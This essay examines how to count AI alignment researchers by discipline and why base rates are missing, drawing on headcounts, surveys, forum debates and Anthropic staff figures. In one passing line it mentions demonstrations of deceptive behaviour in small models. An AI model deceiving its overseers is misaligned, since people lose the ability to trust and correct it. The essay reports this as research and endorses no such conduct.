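# Disciplinary backgrounds of AI alignment researchers: the missing base rates

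## What number is missing, and why does it matter?

AI alignment is the research field that tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems follow the goals people intend for them, and stay responsive to human oversight, as they become more capable. Digital Watch's *Alignment Project to tackle safety risks of advanced AI systems*, a news item on a British funding programme, defines it similarly. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body behind the programme, describes the aim as preventing AI systems from acting in ways that endanger collective security, and acknowledges that making this concrete still requires much research.

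Suppose a company wants its content recommender to benefit users, but never defines "benefit" and measures success by the time they spend on the platform. Posts that leave users angry, misinformed or addicted will then score well, because they hold attention. The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) gives this example in *Math for AI safety*, which appeals to other mathematicians to join the field. Levine divides building an AI system into five stages: defining the desired behaviour, finding a way to measure it, training the system, testing it and deploying it. Specialists in machine learning (the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data) often concentrate on training and testing, and engineers on deployment. The recommender's makers went wrong in the first two stages, which depend on mathematicians, philosophers, economists and others. If Levine is right, alignment needs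 people from well outside machine learning, and it would be useful to know how many it has.

The missing number is the share of alignment researchers who came from each discipline, such as machine learning, physics, mathematics, philosophy or neuroscience. People in the field argue at length about which background serves it best, and they tend to argue from memorable individuals. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), for example, traces AI safety to "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". That may be fair as history, but to judge whether philosophers are unusually good at this work, a reader would also have to know how many other philosophers tried it and produced little.

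### The terms, by way of a baking contest

In alignment, an *insider* is a researcher whose earlier training was in machine learning, and an *outsider* is one who trained in anything else. In a town baking contest that has run for ten years, the insiders would be the entrants who went to baking school, and the outsiders would be the nurses and plumbers who learned at home.

Now someone goes through the old programmes and finds that twelve ribbons went to home bakers and eight to professionals. This kind of count is a *tally*. In alignment, a tally counts influential ideas or papers by the discipline of the people who wrote them. The home bakers won more ribbons, but if nine in ten entrants were home bakers, twelve out of twenty is a rather poor showing. That nine in ten is the *base rate* of home bakers in the contest. In alignment, a discipline's base rate is its share of all alignment researchers.

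Judging a group fairly takes two numbers. The *numerator* is what the group achieved, here the home bakers' twelve ribbons. The *denominator* is the number of home bakers who could have won a ribbon, including those who won nothing. Dividing the first by the second gives the group's *per-capita contribution rate*. In alignment, this would be the number of influential contributions per physicist, or per philosopher. The denominator is hard to count because it consists mostly of people nobody remembers, just as the town hall has photographs only of the winners.

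*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) is a careful count of events in the history of the field's research directions, but it doesn't count people. Work on foundations and strategy falls from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rises to about 60%. This is decent evidence that the field's focus moved from philosophy towards experiment, but much weaker evidence about what happened to the philosophers. The percentages would look similar whether they left, retrained, or stayed in the same numbers while thousands of engineers arrived.

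### What hangs on the answer

Fellowships train newcomers through short supervised projects, and they have to decide whom to admit. The *AIAF Fellowship 2026* (2026) is a paid eight-week programme with six places. Its organisers want a strong machine-learning background, though they also welcome people moving from other fields. With so few places, this preference determines most of the cohort. Whether it is wise depends on how well people from each background have done after being admitted.

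Funders face the same choice with more money. The UK government invites proposals through *The Alignment Project* for grants that typically run from £50,000 to £1 million, and says it wants a greater diversity of ideas and approaches. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the first round. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields that include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The institute says it funded this range of fields because it believes progress in alignment "requires a multidisciplinary effort". That belief is reasonable, but these totals are not evidence for it. To test it, someone would have to sort both the applicants and the winners by field and then track what the winners produced.

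A growing number of AI labs are also recruiting philosophers, according to *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models*, a report by Mohammad, Detrow and Yu (2026) for the American broadcaster NPR. This may reasonably encourage philosophers, but news of hiring doesn't show how many applied or what those hired went on to contribute. Anyone thinking of leaving physics or philosophy for alignment wants to know how people like them have fared, including those who gave up after a year.

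### Should the field recruit physicists?

The idea of recruiting physicists goes back at least a decade. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then executive director of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), discussed it with Jared Kaplan, then an assistant professor of physics at Johns Hopkins University. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, May 24, 2016* (2016) records mostly practical advice. Kaplan thought undergraduates and early graduate students would be more open to changing careers than postdocs, but that their talent is harder to judge because they lack a postdoc's track record. A two-day conference might help, and senior physicists could perhaps be persuaded beforehand so that they could give the subject credibility with junior ones. Kaplan also mentioned a possible summer programme for undergraduates, mainly in computer science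 but potentially in mathematics or physics.

Kaplan thought grants were an inefficient way to change what scientists study. Scientists tend to apply for money to continue their existing work, so redirecting them might take tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. He also expected physicists to raise an awkward question, which was why anyone would recruit them when computer science departments were full of people closer to the problem. The notes contain no answer. A good one would have been a comparison of how physicists and computer scientists had done in alignment so far, but in 2016 there were probably too few of either working on alignment to make that comparison.

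Kaplan went on to lead the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describes how language models improve predictably with size, data and computing power, and to co-found the AI company Anthropic. His career does not prove that recruiting physicists was a good plan, because it is a single case and is well known because it went so well. The scaling laws also concern how capable models become, not whether they do what people intend.

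The best-known recent argument for physicists is John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 post on LessWrong, a discussion site where much alignment research appears. Wentworth, a theoretically inclined alignment researcher, takes it as given that most of the field works on problems because they are easy, like the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight. He spends the post on how this came about.

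Part of Wentworth's explanation is selection. A hypothetical newcomer, Alice, works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to accurately report the information it holds. After some months without progress, she moves to another area. Another newcomer, Bob, works on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He produces small but tangible results and keeps his funding. If this happens across a field, the people who remain are those who chose tractable problems, whether or not the problems mattered. Wentworth adds that newcomers who do glimpse a hard problem see no place to begin, flinch, and find a reason to work on something else.

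The remedy follows from the diagnosis. The field needs people who can see where to begin, and in Wentworth's experience these are "most notably physicists", who tend to see footholds once they understand the hard parts. His example is the crowd at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. He blames the shortage of such people on recruitment through student clubs of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, because the clubs supply fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. The level required is roughly "physics postdoc". He does not mean the certificate, having only an undergraduate degree himself, but he does say that a doctorate in almost any other technical field, machine learning included, fails to convey comparable general skill. (One commenter's entire response to this was the word "Mathematics?")

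Another commenter doubted that the hard parts call for that kind of cleverness, and suggested creativity and a willingness to stay confused for years instead. Wentworth replied that his main point was how much applied mathematics physicists know, not their raw intelligence. He said people usually make a start on an alignment problem by noticing that it resembles something they already know and then borrowing the tools.

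Levine's survey gives a good example of such borrowing, from logic. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, two players would both gain from cooperating, yet each does better by betraying the other. In this version, the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will. Both programs cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Their formal system can prove that if a proof of mutual cooperation exists, both programs will find it and cooperate. The logician Löb proved that whenever a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself, so the proof of mutual cooperation exists.

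The theorem is a lovely result and shows that logic has something to offer the field, but it doesn't show how often logicians who turn to alignment find anything like it. Crediting it to a single discipline is also awkward, because one of its six authors is Yudkowsky, whom *Mind the Gap!* lists as a philosopher.

One reader replied to Wentworth's post by asking whether he had checked if physics postdocs make progress on the core problems or just spend longer staring at them. The reader also asked whether the ILIAD meeting had produced anything after half a year. This objection seems to me right in substance, and it applies with some force to the conference example.

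People who attend an alignment theory conference such as ILIAD have already found something they like in the subject. Physicists who looked at the same problems and saw no way to make progress had no reason to attend, so a visitor would meet few of them, however many there were.

The sceptics' evidence has the same gap. One commenter, who had spent time recruiting for the field in France, said the experiment had already been tried and had failed. The commenter's first example was Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who worked on safety at OpenAI and, in the commenter's view, mostly applied techniques he already knew. The commenter conceded that this was a sample of one, and Aaronson is not a physicist. The second example was a symposium for mathematics olympiad medallists and students of the École normale supérieure in Paris. The commenter reported that the people who succeeded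 in the field in the long run were other people, who already cared about the problem and shared their work online. The symposium is closer to a test, but the commenter gave no attendance figures or count of the motivated people who also failed, and the invited students were much younger than postdocs. A colleague answered that their groups had never really tried to recruit doctoral students.

The same commenter listed what had reduced AI risk most: a proposed Californian safety bill, a short public statement on AI risk, the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and demonstrations of deceptive behaviour in small models. None of these required advanced physics. Wentworth could accept all of this and still disagree, because his subject is the core technical problem and most of the list is policy. The two sides disagree about which achievements count in the numerator as well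 as which people count in the denominator, and a headcount can settle only the question about people.

Other critics defended the insiders directly. One called theoretical work on idealised agents a castle in the clouds, and said alignment became a grounded subject only when researchers began experimenting on real machine-learning models. In this critic's view, the field's great mistake was waiting so long to do so. But this is an argument about methods, and a researcher's background doesn't determine their methods, since a physicist can run experiments on a language model and a machine-learning graduate can prove theorems.

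Wentworth had described a field that draws on ordinary undergraduates. A commenter with data from MATS, a large mentorship programme for alignment researchers, replied that only about 20% of its scholars over roughly four rounds had been undergraduates. Student groups ranked sixth among the main sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations and posts on X. A later reviewer of the post also called Wentworth wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars. These corrections are stronger evidence than the anecdotes because they draw on a count of everyone admitted. But the 20% figure describes career stage in a single programme and doesn't show how many scholars were physicists.

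One reply came from a physics doctoral student who studied field theory. The student feared that AI would kill everyone and wondered how to find out whether a physicist could contribute anything. Some readers recommended fellowships. One warned that MATS would use up the student's energy and push them towards fashionable work, and another advised avoiding the existing field's influence and starting from scratch. It would have helped the student to know how many physicists had taken each of these routes and what became of them.

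Nobody appears to have published a census of alignment researchers by discipline. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts the field's staff by research area, so a former physicist who now studies robustness would be counted under robustness. It finds the largest numbers in empirical topics such as the alignment and robustness of language models. There are also surveys, such as *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), which drew on about 125 alignment researchers. The remaining evidence on backgrounds consists of staff lists and fellowship cohorts, each a partial count of a different part of the field.

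## Who counts as an alignment researcher, and from which discipline?

A census of alignment researchers by discipline must start with a sampling frame, which is the list of people to count, and a coding rule, which assigns each person on the list to a discipline. Changing either one can change the measured share of outsiders by tens of percentage points.

### Counting people by where they work

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* is probably the fullest public headcount. It estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. One FTE is a full-time job, or several part-time jobs that add up to one. His 2022 estimates were 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

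McAleese listed organisations working on AI safety and estimated how many people work at each. He searched for them partly with an AI research tool, and Ryan Kidd of the MATS mentorship programme gave him further data. He based each estimate on the group's team page, LinkedIn and published work, and calls the result "an intuitive guess". The technical list has 70 organisations with 629 full-time equivalents, or 604 without the closed organisations. The largest entries are the UK's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40) and METR, which tests what AI models can do (31).

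The total is a sum of guesses, and some were wrong. A reader noticed that Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, was listed twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese removed the duplicate, and the entry is now 30. In 2022 he estimated that there were 277 technical researchers, with a range of 99 to 558. The 2025 total has no range, but the method is much the same, so the uncertainty is probably still large.

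Part of the doubling since 2022 comes from the newer list including more organisations. The figures for earlier years are even less reliable, because McAleese assumes that every organisation had its present staff from the day it was founded, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. One reader remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI in 2015, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that the model's figure was too high. This matters to anyone who wants to estimate researcher-years (one person working on alignment for one year) and not just the current headcount.

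Another reader pointed out that each new version had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true current total might be 50 to 100% higher than estimated, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese attributed the revisions to the longer list and a change of model. This explains the changes to past figures reasonably well, but the current estimate may still leave people out.

Some of the missing people are academics. McAleese lists about a dozen university groups, mostly under the name of the professor who runs them. But he agreed with an academic in technical safety who objected that he was really counting people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and that plenty of safety research happens elsewhere. A language-model researcher who spends half the week on new alignment methods and half on ordinary benchmarks isn't counted at all.

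The 2025 list also leaves out most independent researchers. The 2022 count included a row for about 80 "other" people, more than a quarter of the technical total. McAleese found them by going through the people who post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, and they included independents, students and trainees. The 2025 list has no such row, though it includes two individuals as one-person organisations. John Wentworth, who made the case for recruiting physicists, was one of McAleese's examples of an independent researcher in 2022 and has no entry in 2025. If people without machine-learning credentials find it harder to get hired, and so more often work alone, this omission lowers their apparent share.

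Part-time researchers can be counted as individuals or as full-time equivalents (FTEs). Ten philosophers who each spend one day a week on alignment amount to two FTEs, but any of the ten might have an influential idea. Either unit is a defensible denominator, as long as engineers are counted the same way.

### The people inside the labs

Staff at the large AI companies are the hardest to count. McAleese lists the equivalent of 40 full-time technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, 85 in total. Several readers found this low, and one thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he counts teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), but conceded that many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

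Nobody seems to have repeated his count in 2026, but the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated the AI companies' safety staff in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* and concluded that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an online summary of the column, puts them at about 373 full-time staff across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. It also cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

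The gap between 15 people at OpenAI and 200 is too large to be explained by six months of hiring, so the two counts probably cover different jobs. Mentat notes that Olson does not define "safety role", which could cover alignment research, policy, trust-and-safety work and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults). Few people would call some of this work, such as screening accounts for fraud, alignment research.

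The choice also affects the share of outsiders. If, for illustration, outsiders made up 20% of safety staff at the companies and 50% everywhere else, McAleese's count of 85 company researchers among 604 would put the overall share at 46%. Replacing the 85 with 373 would lower it to 37%.

Reorganisations make it harder to tell who counts as an alignment researcher. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged its safety and research groups under a new vice-president in July 2026, as its head of safety left. After such a merger, membership of a safety team is a less reliable guide to who works on safety, so anyone counting researchers has to ask what each person does.

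The same question arises on a larger scale with the non-technical list. Its biggest entries are the European AI Office, with 50 FTEs, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, with 40. McAleese listed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks McAleese had in mind. If everyone on the technical list had trained in machine learning and nobody on the non-technical list had, people from outside machine learning would make up 45% of the combined field and none of the technical field. An argument about whether physicists should work on alignment is about the technical list, although a lawyer drafting AI regulations may well do more good than a theorist.

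### Counting people by what they publish

One can also count alignment researchers by starting from papers and identifying who wrote them. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller do this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, using 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning and AI in general, five cover natural language processing (how computers handle human language), and three specialise in ethics, fairness or security.

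To find relevant papers, they read surveys of both fields and drew up 114 keywords typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems. A language model then judged whether each paper that matched at least one keyword really belonged. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller also use the keywords to classify papers by field. A paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matches, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. A paper counts as pure safety if it scores 1, pure ethics if it scores 0, and mixed if it scores anything in between. This gives 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. They then label authors in the same way, by combining the scores of each author's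 papers.

They count 9,634 pure safety authors, sixteen times McAleese's total for technical staff. The gap is partly because they include anyone who published over six years, while McAleese tries to count staff at one moment. Most of the rest is probably occasional authors, since 78% of the 20,690 have only one paper in the collection. Only 1,233 of the 4,564 with at least two papers are pure safety. That drop is partly due to the scoring, since each additional paper is another chance to match an ethics keyword. The mixed group makes up 18% of all authors but 51% of those with two or more papers.

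The choice of conferences is the more serious problem for a count by discipline. Nine of the twelve are general AI, machine-learning or language-processing venues, so most authors are on the list because reviewers there accepted their work. The list therefore includes an engineer with a single paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) but omits a philosopher who publishes in journals or a mathematician who posts proofs on the Alignment Forum. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they leave out journals, company reports and preprints. That is reasonable for studying who collaborates with whom, but their list would almost certainly underestimate the share of outsiders.

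Roytburg and Miller would also like safety and ethics to become one discipline of alignment. That definition would roughly double the number of people counted as alignment researchers and probably bring in many more from law, philosophy and the social sciences. Their results suggest that the merger hasn't happened yet, since 83% of collaborations in their network of repeat authors stay within one camp. A surveyor who started with safety researchers and asked each for the names of co-authors would seldom reach ethics researchers.

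The most useful list for comparing outsiders with insiders would probably include everyone who spends most of their working time on technical alignment, wherever they work or publish. Nobody has yet compiled one. Even a perfect list of names would not show what each person had trained in, which neither McAleese nor Roytburg and Miller recorded.

### Five ways to code one career

A hypothetical researcher, Marta, has a bachelor's degree and a doctorate in physics, worked for three years as a machine-learning engineer and then moved into alignment. Whether she counts as an outsider depends on which part of this history the coding rule uses.

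A rule based on first degrees makes Marta a physicist and therefore an outsider. First degrees are easy to look up, but they record a choice that most people make at about eighteen. The rule also tends to count older researchers as outsiders, because they had few chances to take a first degree in machine learning.

Coding by highest degree gives the same answer for Marta and is generally more informative, because a doctorate is years of training in one subject. But it ignores later work, so Marta would get the same code if she had gone straight from her thesis into alignment instead of spending three years in engineering. Both degree rules fail for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who never went to university.

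If researchers are classified by their last job before alignment, she counts as an insider, because hers was in machine learning. This rule best reflects the skills she had when she started. It works less well for people who come straight from university, or who took their last job only for the income while they applied for fellowships.

A rule that classifies researchers by their publications needs a cut-off date. Marta published in physics journals before her move, so she is an outsider if only those papers count. If later papers count too, she becomes an insider, because her alignment papers at machine-learning conferences outnumber the physics ones. Without a cut-off, the rule would classify most successful experimental researchers as insiders, whatever they did before, and so would be useless for finding out whether outsiders succeed.

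The last option is to ask Marta. She might call herself a physicist, particularly to other physicists, but write "machine-learning researcher" on a job application. Self-description can reflect things that no certificate shows, such as which tools she tries first, but it also depends on who is asking and why.

Vael Gates used two of these approaches in interviews with 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI, held in February and March 2022 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates asked each person their field during the interview, and also looked it up from their website and the interests listed on their Google Scholar profile. Gates used only the looked-up fields to analyze which researchers were most open to arguments about AI risk. Those fields are also partly self-described, because researchers write their own Google Scholar interests, sometimes years before someone looks them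 up.

The interviews can't supply a base rate for alignment because the fields were branches of AI, such as computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by reward), and only three interviewees already worked on alignment. Gates also called the results by field "chaotic" and warned readers not to trust most of them. A future survey could borrow the double recording, because comparing each person's two answers would show how often the choice of rule matters.

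### The same ten people under each rule

The table below covers Marta and nine other invented researchers. "Out" means the person is an outsider under that rule, and "in" means an insider. "CS" means training or work in computer science that did not involve machine learning. The publication rule counts only work published before the person moved into alignment.

| Career before alignment | First degree | Highest degree | Last job | Publications | Self-description |
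|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics degree and PhD, machine-learning engineer (Marta) | out | out | in | out | out |
| Mathematics degree, machine-learning PhD, research scientist in machine learning | out | in | in | in | out |
| Computer science degree, machine-learning PhD, research scientist in machine learning | CS | in | in | in | in |
| Computer science degree, PhD on programming languages, software engineer | CS | CS | CS | CS | CS |
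| Philosophy degree and PhD, philosophy lecturer | out | out | out | out | out |
| Machine-learning degree, machine-learning engineer | in | in | in | in | in |
| Neuroscience degree, PhD in computational neuroscience, postdoc in machine learning | out | out | in | in | out |
| Physics degree, machine-learning master's, machine-learning engineer | out | in | in | in | in |
| Mathematics degree and PhD, mathematics lecturer | out | out | out | out | out |
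| Machine-learning degree and PhD, research scientist in machine learning | in | in | in | in | in |
| **Outsiders, if CS counts as outside** | **8** | **5** | **3** | **4** | **6** |
| **Outsiders, if CS counts as inside** | **6** | **4** | **2** | **3** | **5** |

Outsiders make up from 20% to 80% of the same ten people, depending on the rule. The careers are invented, and the share would vary less in a real sample with fewer changes of direction. But this argument is about outsiders, and every outsider in alignment has changed direction at least once.

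A wide range does little harm as long as everyone states their rule, but serious errors come from using one rule for the numerator and another for the denominator. Suppose that each of the ten has had one influential idea, so background makes no difference. A historian who sorts the ideas by their authors' first degrees, and counts computer science as an outside discipline, will credit outsiders with eight and insiders with two. If the headcount comes from a survey that asked about last jobs, it will include three outsiders and seven insiders. Outsiders then appear to have had 2.7 ideas each and insiders 0.29. The rate ratio, the outsiders' rate divided by the insiders', is above nine when the true value is 1.

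This mistake is easy to make because a profile of a famous researcher usually mentions that she began as a physicist, while a company's staff page is more likely to give her last job. It is safest to record degrees, jobs and dates first and code them later, so that anyone who dislikes the coding rule can apply another. If there has to be one rule, highest degree is a sensible default. It is public for most people, doesn't change when they move into alignment, and reflects more training than a first degree does. Its main failing is that it ignores the machine-learning work of people like Marta.

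### Mixed degrees and computer science

Some researchers are hard to assign to a single discipline. A joint degree in mathematics and philosophy belongs to two, and a doctorate in computational neuroscience may have consisted largely of training neural networks. Statistics is also hard to separate from machine learning, because so much of machine learning grew out of it. One option is to count such people as half in each discipline, which keeps the total correct but produces fractional counts. Another is to read each person's thesis and choose one discipline. This is slower, and two readers may choose differently, so it helps to have both classify the same people and to report how often they agree.

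Computer science without machine learning is the harder case, because so many people may fall into it. A diploma usually says "computer science" whether its holder worked on neural networks or databases. The strict definition of an insider excludes the database specialist along with the philosopher. Many people would find that odd, since the specialist can program and probably took a course or two in machine learning. But counting everyone in computer science as an insider would include theorists whose daily work is closer to pure mathematics.

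A critic of Wentworth's proposal cited one such theorist, Scott Aaronson, as a failed test of it. If computer scientists count as insiders, his case is not evidence about outsiders.

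## What do surveys and staff counts say about researchers' backgrounds?

AE Studio, a for-profit company that also does alignment research, had a good chance to ask alignment researchers what they trained in when about 125 of them filled in its questionnaire in spring 2024. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) covers this survey and a parallel one of about 250 people in effective altruism.

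### The AE Studio survey

Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all the researchers in their survey by posting a link to a Google form on LessWrong. For each respondent who held a grant for alignment work, the company donated $40 to a charity of the respondent's choice. Most respondents were under 30, and men outnumbered women by about nine to one. About 40% had been in the field for two years or more, and 18% were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation.

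The form began with questions about people's involvement and role in the field, followed by long sets of questions on personality and moral values, and then statements about alignment to agree or disagree with. More than 55% of respondents agreed that the field should be more multidisciplinary, though they expected their colleagues to be lukewarm about the idea. Women were slightly less likely than men to agree that alignment researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics, engineering or something similar.

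These answers are opinions about who should be in the field, and they don't show who is in it now. Respondents might want more variety whether the field was all computer scientists or already half philosophers. The write-up gives no breakdown by discipline, and its description of the questionnaire mentions no question about degrees or field of study. AE Studio published the anonymised answers, so anyone can check them for an unreported question about background. If there isn't one, nobody can look up the respondents' backgrounds, because their names aren't included.

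In the free-text boxes, one respondent thought that computer scientists who "don't know much about human nature" dominate the field. Others described the typical alignment researcher as having a scientific or technical background and strong mathematical skills. These remarks are plausible, but people's impressions of a field depend heavily on whom they work with. Someone on an interpretability team in San Francisco will form a different impression from someone in a decision theory reading group.

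### Who filled in the form?

One commenter started the survey but gave up. It was longer than advertised, many of its compulsory questions seemed uninteresting, and the company behind it was new to the field and probably unknown to most people in it. The commenter guessed that those who finished were mostly junior and less involved, and that many of the "leaders" ran small or informal groups.

AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. It also listed employers respondents had named, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research. The form took about 15 minutes, so the $40 donation came to $160 an hour, which the company thought was enough to make filling it in worthwhile.

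The funding figure is good evidence against the charge that the respondents were hobbyists. The list of employers is weaker evidence, because a single respondent is enough to put OpenAI on it. Its 25 entries include AI Safety Camp twice, once under its initials, and omit Google DeepMind. The donations also give the critic some support. Of the 93 respondents who earned a donation, 63 gave it to AI Safety Camp or MATS, both of which train newcomers. People can admire a training programme without having recently attended it, but senior researchers would probably have distributed their donations differently.

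MATS replied with figures that allow a rough check of the survey's gender ratio. In its winter 2023–24 programme, men outnumbered women four to one among scholars and twelve to one among mentors. The survey's ratio of nine to one falls between the two, as one would expect from a mixture of junior and senior people. This check is possible only because both organisations had asked about gender.

MATS also asked which established fields alignment needed more of. AE Studio answered that respondents had named cognitive psychology, neuroscience, game theory, behavioural science, ethics, law, sociology and philosophy, but had made few practical proposals for involving those fields. Nobody in the exchange said how many people from them already worked on alignment.

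A last commenter asked what proportion of all alignment researchers had taken part. McAleese's estimates of about 300 technical researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025 suggest between a fifth and two-fifths. That would be a respectable response rate for a form posted on a website if the respondents were representative, but their disciplines may well differ from those of the researchers who didn't answer. A self-taught theorist who posts on LessWrong every week was much more likely to see the form than a machine-learning engineer who never reads the site.

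### Nine physicists among 24 staff

A much smaller count did record what people had studied. Andy Jones, an early employee of Anthropic, posted it as a comment on a careers article. The comment probably dates from 2022, and Jones had made the count "a while ago", so the figures may describe the company in its first year.

Anthropic then had 24 technical staff, of whom 12 had doctorates. Nine of the doctorates were in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. None was in machine learning, although the company had hired two people with machine-learning doctorates by the time Jones wrote. Among the 12 staff without doctorates, computer science graduates were the largest group, and the others had studied physics, mathematics, engineering or biology. One person had a GED, an American certificate equivalent to finishing high school. (In the first version the doctorates added up to 13. A reader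 asked whether somebody had two, and Jones corrected the slip.)

At early Anthropic, 9 of the 12 staff with doctorates, or 75%, had them in physics. Those nine people made up 37.5% of the 24 technical staff. Saying that three-quarters of early Anthropic were physicists mistakes the share among doctorate holders for the share among all technical staff.

Even the 37.5% figure excludes staff who had studied physics without taking a doctorate. Jones doesn't say how many did, but his description implies a range. If each field he names had at least one graduate among the 12, and computer science had more than any other, then one to four of them had studied physics. Counting everyone by the field of their highest degree would give 10 to 13 physicists, or 42% to 54% of the staff. On the same assumptions, at most eight of the 24 had their highest degree in computer science, so at least two-thirds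 had trained in something else or had no degree.

This apparently striking result for outsiders depends on classifying people by their degrees. The physicist Jared Kaplan had worked on scaling laws before he co-founded Anthropic, so classifying people by earlier work in machine learning would make him an insider, and might do the same for several of his colleagues. Jones himself had worked as a quantitative trader and a machine-learning researcher.

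The company's hiring preferences probably explain part of the pattern. In other comments, Jones wrote that Anthropic wanted very good software engineers with experience of numerical computing and distributed systems, and was less concerned about machine learning. He thought that someone who already knew calculus, linear algebra and probability could learn enough machine learning in a few months of full-time work that it would no longer hold them back. An employer who believes this will hire many physicists, whether or not physicists are better at alignment.

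The count also covers technical staff in general, including people who built and ran the company's models, and Jones doesn't separate them from those working on alignment. He called Anthropic unusual and did not expect its mix of backgrounds to hold for the wider field, though he thought it reflected a general shift towards empirical work. Anthropic has since grown so much that a count of 24 people is very weak evidence of who works there now.

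### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, gives two newer figures. About half of the technical staff had no earlier experience in machine learning, and about half have doctorates. The first figure is more useful here because it is close to a count of outsiders. It classifies people by experience, so a physicist who spent two years at another AI company before joining would presumably fall in the experienced half. The page doesn't list the fields the other half came from. Anthropic also has a reason to sound open to newcomers when recruiting, though that doesn't make the figure wrong.

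An outside count, described in SuanNi's article *Anthropic's Talent Profile* on BestHub, gives a rather different picture. The talent lead at Fonzi AI analysed the résumés of 1,680 Anthropic engineers, with figures running to June 2026. The article reports that only 13.7% of them, about 230 people, hold a doctorate. Computer science is the most common degree subject, with 819 degrees, followed by mathematics, physics and computer engineering, while philosophy accounts for 13.

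The résumé count's 13.7% is hard to reconcile with the careers page's "about half". For both to be true of Anthropic at the same time, the company would need about 1,200 technical staff beyond the 1,680 counted, all with doctorates. More likely, the two figures cover different people or different dates. About two-thirds of the engineers in the résumé count arrived after the start of 2025, so the careers page may describe an earlier, more academic staff. The résumé count may also have left out many researchers. Job titles don't help much in checking this, because 80% of the engineers share the title "Member of Technical Staff".

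Either way, the physicists' share has probably fallen considerably. People with physics doctorates alone made up more than a third of the staff in Jones's count. In 2026 they make up at most about 14% of the engineers, which is the share with a doctorate in any field.

Between Jones's count and the résumé count, the number of philosophers rose from two to 13, but their share of staff fell from 8% (of 24) to 0.8% (of 1,680). News reports about philosophers at the labs, without staff totals, could easily lead a reader to conclude that philosophy is taking up a growing part of them. In April, for example, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had said the company employs several philosophers, and that a Cambridge researcher had announced a job as a philosopher at Google DeepMind.

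The comparison is rough because Jones counted philosophy doctorates across the technical staff, whereas the newer figure covers philosophy degrees among engineers and may leave out anyone the company hired specifically as a philosopher. Even so, Anthropic would need more than 100 additional philosophers to bring the share back to 8% of a group that size, and "several" doesn't suggest that many.

Nobody seems to have published a similar breakdown for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the UK's AI Security Institute. There also seems to be none for the people at Anthropic who work on alignment, which would be more useful for this argument than any figure for the whole company. MATS has more recently interviewed team leads, founders and hiring managers across the field about the staff they need, but it describes the result as a synthesis of impressions and "not a quantitative study". Interviews like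 these can show what backgrounds employers are looking for, but not how common those backgrounds are among their current staff.

### Eleven careers and three small institutes

Jones posted his count under *How to become an AI safety researcher*, a careers article written as part of a project at the organisation Nonlinear. The article is based on conversations with eleven people in the field and suggests a different mix of backgrounds. All eleven had studied at least one scientific or technical subject at university, most often computer science or mathematics. Nearly all had started a doctorate, although three had dropped out.

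The article's short biographies give enough detail to classify some of the people in the sample by field. At least five had begun or finished doctorates in artificial intelligence, machine learning or computer science. Only Vael Gates, who studied neuroscience and later interviewed 97 AI researchers, is clearly described as having a doctorate in another field. Gates told the interviewer that they should not be considered an AI safety researcher. If Gates is excluded for that reason, no one left in the sample is clearly described as having a doctorate from outside these fields.

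None of the eleven is described as having a physics doctorate, while Jones found nine among 24 people. Both samples are too small and too selective to generalize from. The interviewer chose the eleven, and the article states that they are not a random sample and include only people who had made it into the field. Jones used a better method, counting everyone on the technical staff, but did so at a single company whose founders had their own hiring preferences. Because the two sources differ, citing only one could mislead readers about how common physicists are in alignment.

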